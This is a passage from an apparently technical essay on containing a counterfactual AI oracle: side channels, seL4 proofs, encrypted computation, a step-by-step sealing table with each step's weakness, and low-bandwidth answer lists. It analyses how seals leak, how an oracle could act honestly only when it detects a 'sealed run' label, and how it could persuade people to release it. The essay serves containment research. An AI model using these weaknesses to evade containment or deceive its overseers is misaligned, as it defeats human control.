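The second-level cache still leaked 50.5 thousandths of a bit per observation, probably because of the prefetcher, a circuit that loads data before a program requests it. At that rate, a deliberate sender would need about 20 observations to transmit one bit. Turning the prefetcher off cut the leak to 6.4 thousandths of a bit.

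Lipner's warning looks too pessimistic for these channels. On the x86 processor, most test programs ran less than 2% slower when part of the cache was reserved for other programs. In tests on x86 and Arm processors, the fixed waiting time added 0.2–0.7%. One program slowed by 5.5% in total, but some ran faster because other programs could no longer disturb their share of the cache.

However, the method doesn't protect the memory bus, and it would not have stopped the memory-controller channel that Song and colleagues found between two GPUs working at once. Because the bus is unprotected, Ge and colleagues allow only one security domain to run at a time to confine a program completely. An oracle operator can meet this condition by never running the sending program while the oracle is working.

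Ordinary processors are another obstacle. In *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, Sison (2026) reports that the x86 and Arm chips his group tested had no instruction for clearing some of their hidden state. A research platform based on RISC-V, an open processor design, now has the missing features. In *fence.t.s*, Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024) added a clearing instruction to a faster RISC-V core, which closed all the timing channels within the core and reduced performance by 1.0%.

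### How far the seL4 proofs reach

The seL4 Foundation has announced a completed proof that, under listed assumptions, the seL4 kernel isolates programs from one another on 64-bit Arm processors. The kernel's confidentiality proofs cover leaks through stored data but not through timing.

*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) proves that a kernel enforces time protection if its formal model is secure and records every memory address that a program might access, and if the hardware meets certain requirements. The result covers a single core and excludes power, temperature, sound and electromagnetic signals.

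The group still has to show that seL4 meets the first condition. In a September talk, *Where are we with Time Protection?*, Sison (2026) reported that the proof for the kernel's abstract model was still in progress, as was the work to extend it to the C code. An earlier approach had caused more than 685 breakages in the existing proofs, so the group changed its method.

The same talk describes a problem with one-way data feeds, which an oracle machine needs to receive the true outcome F without sending anything back. If the sender and receiver share memory, the receiver's reads can push the sender's data out of a cache. The sender's next access is then slow, which reveals to the sender what the receiver has been doing. Copying the data between separate areas of memory closes this channel, at an overhead of about 19–34% per page of memory. This overhead would matter little for an oracle, which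 needs only a few numbers for each question.

Acknowledgements create a similar problem on a network. Kang and Moskowitz note in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* that sending data reliably to a more secret system requires acknowledgements, which can leak information back to the sender. Their device, the Pump, sits between the two systems and limits the leak by controlling the stream of acknowledgements. An oracle's operator could avoid acknowledgements by sending each outcome many times over a one-way link.

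### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The result is also encrypted, and only someone with the key can read it. If the oracle ran this way, copies left in memory, on disks or in logs would be unreadable. The program couldn't branch on a value it couldn't read, so its steps wouldn't depend on the answer.

Whoever holds the key can still read an encrypted answer. Encryption also fails if the operator has an unencrypted copy of the model, because staff could break the rules and ask it the question again. To prevent this, the operator would have to encrypt the weights too.

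Babcock and colleagues class this as heavy containment, the kind with a very high cost in computing performance. If only the erased 1% of runs use encryption, and encryption makes a run s times as expensive, the total computing cost is multiplied by

0.99 + 0.01s

A 100-fold slowdown would roughly double the total, while a 10,000-fold slowdown would multiply it by 101. The operator would need to know before each run whether to encrypt it.

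Encrypting only the scoring step would need far less computing. Squared error takes one subtraction and one multiplication, so the grader could score a stored answer without decrypting it. The key holder would then decrypt only the score. This would protect the answer during its three months in storage, but the language model would still have written it in readable form.

### Keeping facts out of a computation

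Most of these defences try to keep information in. The online post *Side-channels* argues that keeping information out is much easier. Someone outside a computer can study its sound, timing or magnetic field. An AI running inside can't do the same if it is a deterministic function and the computer calculates it correctly, because the result then depends only on the inputs and not on the physical surroundings.

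The argument holds only if the sandbox has error-correcting memory and no clock, network or source of randomness, and if the inputs contain no clues to whatever the AI is not supposed to learn. A program that learns Go by playing against itself meets the condition on inputs, but one trained on a large collection of web pages doesn't.

Commenters on the post objected that rounding errors in a long sum can show how the hardware divided up the work, which gives clues about its design. They added that large models need many processors working in parallel, that small differences in the order of their work could serve as a crude clock, and that cosmic rays can flip bits. The post's author replied that blockchain programs already run deterministically and that memory faults are rare. The author's figures, 0.2 to 20 faults per billion device-hours and 1 to 3 million device-hours to train GPT-3, give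 an expected 0.0002 to 0.06 faults in the whole training run. Parallel computing seems the more serious objection, because *Side-channels* itself says that labs don't enforce determinism by default.

An oracle that forecasts share prices fails the second condition. It needs information about companies, investors and the news, and that material would also include a lot about how people react to forecasts. An operator could remove articles about the oracle itself, but not everything from which a capable system could infer its situation.

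The argument still helps with hiding narrower facts from the oracle. An operator can give it a fixed data file and keep out anything that happens later, including whether people will read the answer. But non-observation requires stopping information from leaving the machine, and an observer can use any physical effect to obtain it. Determinism makes this harder, because anyone who reruns the same question with the same data and settings gets an exact copy of the erased answer.

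### Drawing the erasure before or after the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke don't say whether the random draw happens before or after the oracle answers. The order affects how many runs need protection and what the oracle could find out.

| | Draw before the run | Draw after the answer is stored |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that need full protection, out of 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Could the oracle learn the result while answering? | Yes, if it leaks into the run | No, because there is no result yet |
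| Could an observer know which run to watch? | Yes, if the result leaks | No |
| Could the answer affect the draw? | No | Yes, if the random source depends on the run |

Drawing the runs to be erased before starting them saves a lot of time. If only the ten erased runs take the full 80 seconds and the others average 20, all 1,000 take 5.7 hours instead of 22. The difference couldn't affect the computation of a deterministic oracle without a clock. This relies on keeping the oracle from receiving one fact, whether its run will be erased, which is easier than keeping information from leaking out.

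A mistake would do more damage if the draw came before the answer, though. If a program put a label such as "sealed run" in the oracle's input, the oracle could learn to be honest only when the label was present. The accidents with hidden reasoning at Anthropic and OpenAI show that this kind of error is realistic. If the draw comes after the answer, a faulty seal might leak a few bits about some erased answers, but the oracle still can't tell the two kinds of episode apart.

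Sealing every run and drawing afterwards is therefore safer for protections that add little overhead, such as fixed running times. A good compromise is to have a separate device make the draw early and reveal it only once the answer is in storage. The answer then can't affect the draw, and neither the oracle nor the staff know which run matters, but the operator still has to protect all 1,000 runs. Drawing and revealing the result first makes sense mainly for defences that need a lot of computing power, such as encrypted computation.

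### One erased answer from draw to wipe

The table shows how one answer moves through a machine that combines these elements and uses the separate device for the draw. "Proof" means that the program is small enough for existing methods to verify, not that anybody has verified it.

| Step | What happens | Enforced by | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw | A device with no incoming connection makes the draw and hides the result | Physics | Its maker could have made the draws predictable |
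| Load | Staff load the question and a fixed data file, then unplug the cable | Physics | The file could contain unwanted clues |
| Compute | The oracle writes exactly 256 tokens | Testing | The GPU's driver and power use |
| Wait | The machine does dummy work until 80 seconds have passed | Testing | A power meter might distinguish dummy work from real work |
| Store | A small program encrypts the answer in a fixed-size file | Proof | The proof assumes sound encryption and correct hardware |
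| Reveal | The device reveals an erasure, and the release program keeps the file sealed | Proof | Someone could replace the program |
| First wipe | The machine clears its working memory and loses power | Testing | Copies on drives that nobody knew about |
| Hold | The file stays sealed for three months unless five of seven people agree to open it | Trust | The seven could collude |
| Receive F | The outcome arrives over a one-way link | Physics | Its source could be wrong |
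| Score | The grader calculates the error in a fixed number of steps | Proof | The proof doesn't cover power use |
| Learn | Training adjusts the oracle's weights | None of these | Later answers depend on the erased one |
| Last wipe | Staff destroy the encryption key | Trust | Somebody may have copied it |

Proof is available for the small programs but not for the language model, which is the largest and most complicated part. The longest step, the three-month wait, relies on people.

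Testing can put an upper limit on the leak rate, but only for the steps and channels it measures. As with the audits of reward code, about 300 dummy answers without a detected leak show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 show that it is below 0.1%. Small leaks at different steps add up. If eight steps each leaked independently in 0.1% of episodes, about 0.8% of erased answers would leak somewhere, close to the 1% break-even probability in one of the earlier examples.

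### Accepting a few bits

If no machine can prevent every leak, an operator can instead limit the harm any answer could do. Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, chooses from a list of answers that people have already judged safe. The shortest list contains only "yes" and "no", neither of which is likely to persuade anyone to release the oracle. For a longer list, the designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only answers shorter than that. Babcock and colleagues mention a stricter variant that shuffles the answers to several yes-or-no questions before anyone sees them.

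People always read this oracle's answers, so it doesn't need non-observation. One of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples asks which stock on a list will do best over the next week. The reward is

R = (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of stocks and r is the rank of the chosen one. With 32 stocks, the best performer earns 1 and the worst earns 0. The oracle can also handle questions that are hard to score in a sealed system. To find a promising research project, people could fund the oracle's choice and a random one, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

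Limiting the oracle to a short list of answers protects against a persuasive argument for releasing it, but announcing an answer can still make it true, for example if investors rush to buy whichever stock the oracle names. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer if the oracle stayed silent is still the best answer when it speaks. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely.

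Restricting a model to a short list of answers doesn't limit what leaks through side channels. If a model reasons at length before answering "yes" or "no", its answer carries at most one bit, but its running time could reveal several more bits about its reasoning. To keep the total at one bit, the operator would need to release every answer after the same fixed delay.

Combining the two designs would partly protect an operator if a seal failed. A counterfactual oracle restricted to a safe list could leak an entire erased answer without revealing a dangerous message. The leak might still change F, but it would give the oracle less room to manipulate people, which raises the break-even leak probability.

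The limit has to apply to the total leaked across all answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke's warning about combining two safe 5-bit answers also applies to leaks from buckets. A leak of two bits per erased answer is well below a 5-bit limit, but ten such answers can together carry 20 bits, enough for more than a million different messages.

An oracle would have a reason to build a message this way only if it gained from the combined effect. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require that each reward depend on a single answer. Their rule of scoring one part of a divided question before asking for the next is practical when the outcome is known within minutes. In the earlier example, with three-month forecasts, about 90 answers are waiting to be scored at any time. Scoring each one before asking the next question would limit the operator to four forecasts a year.
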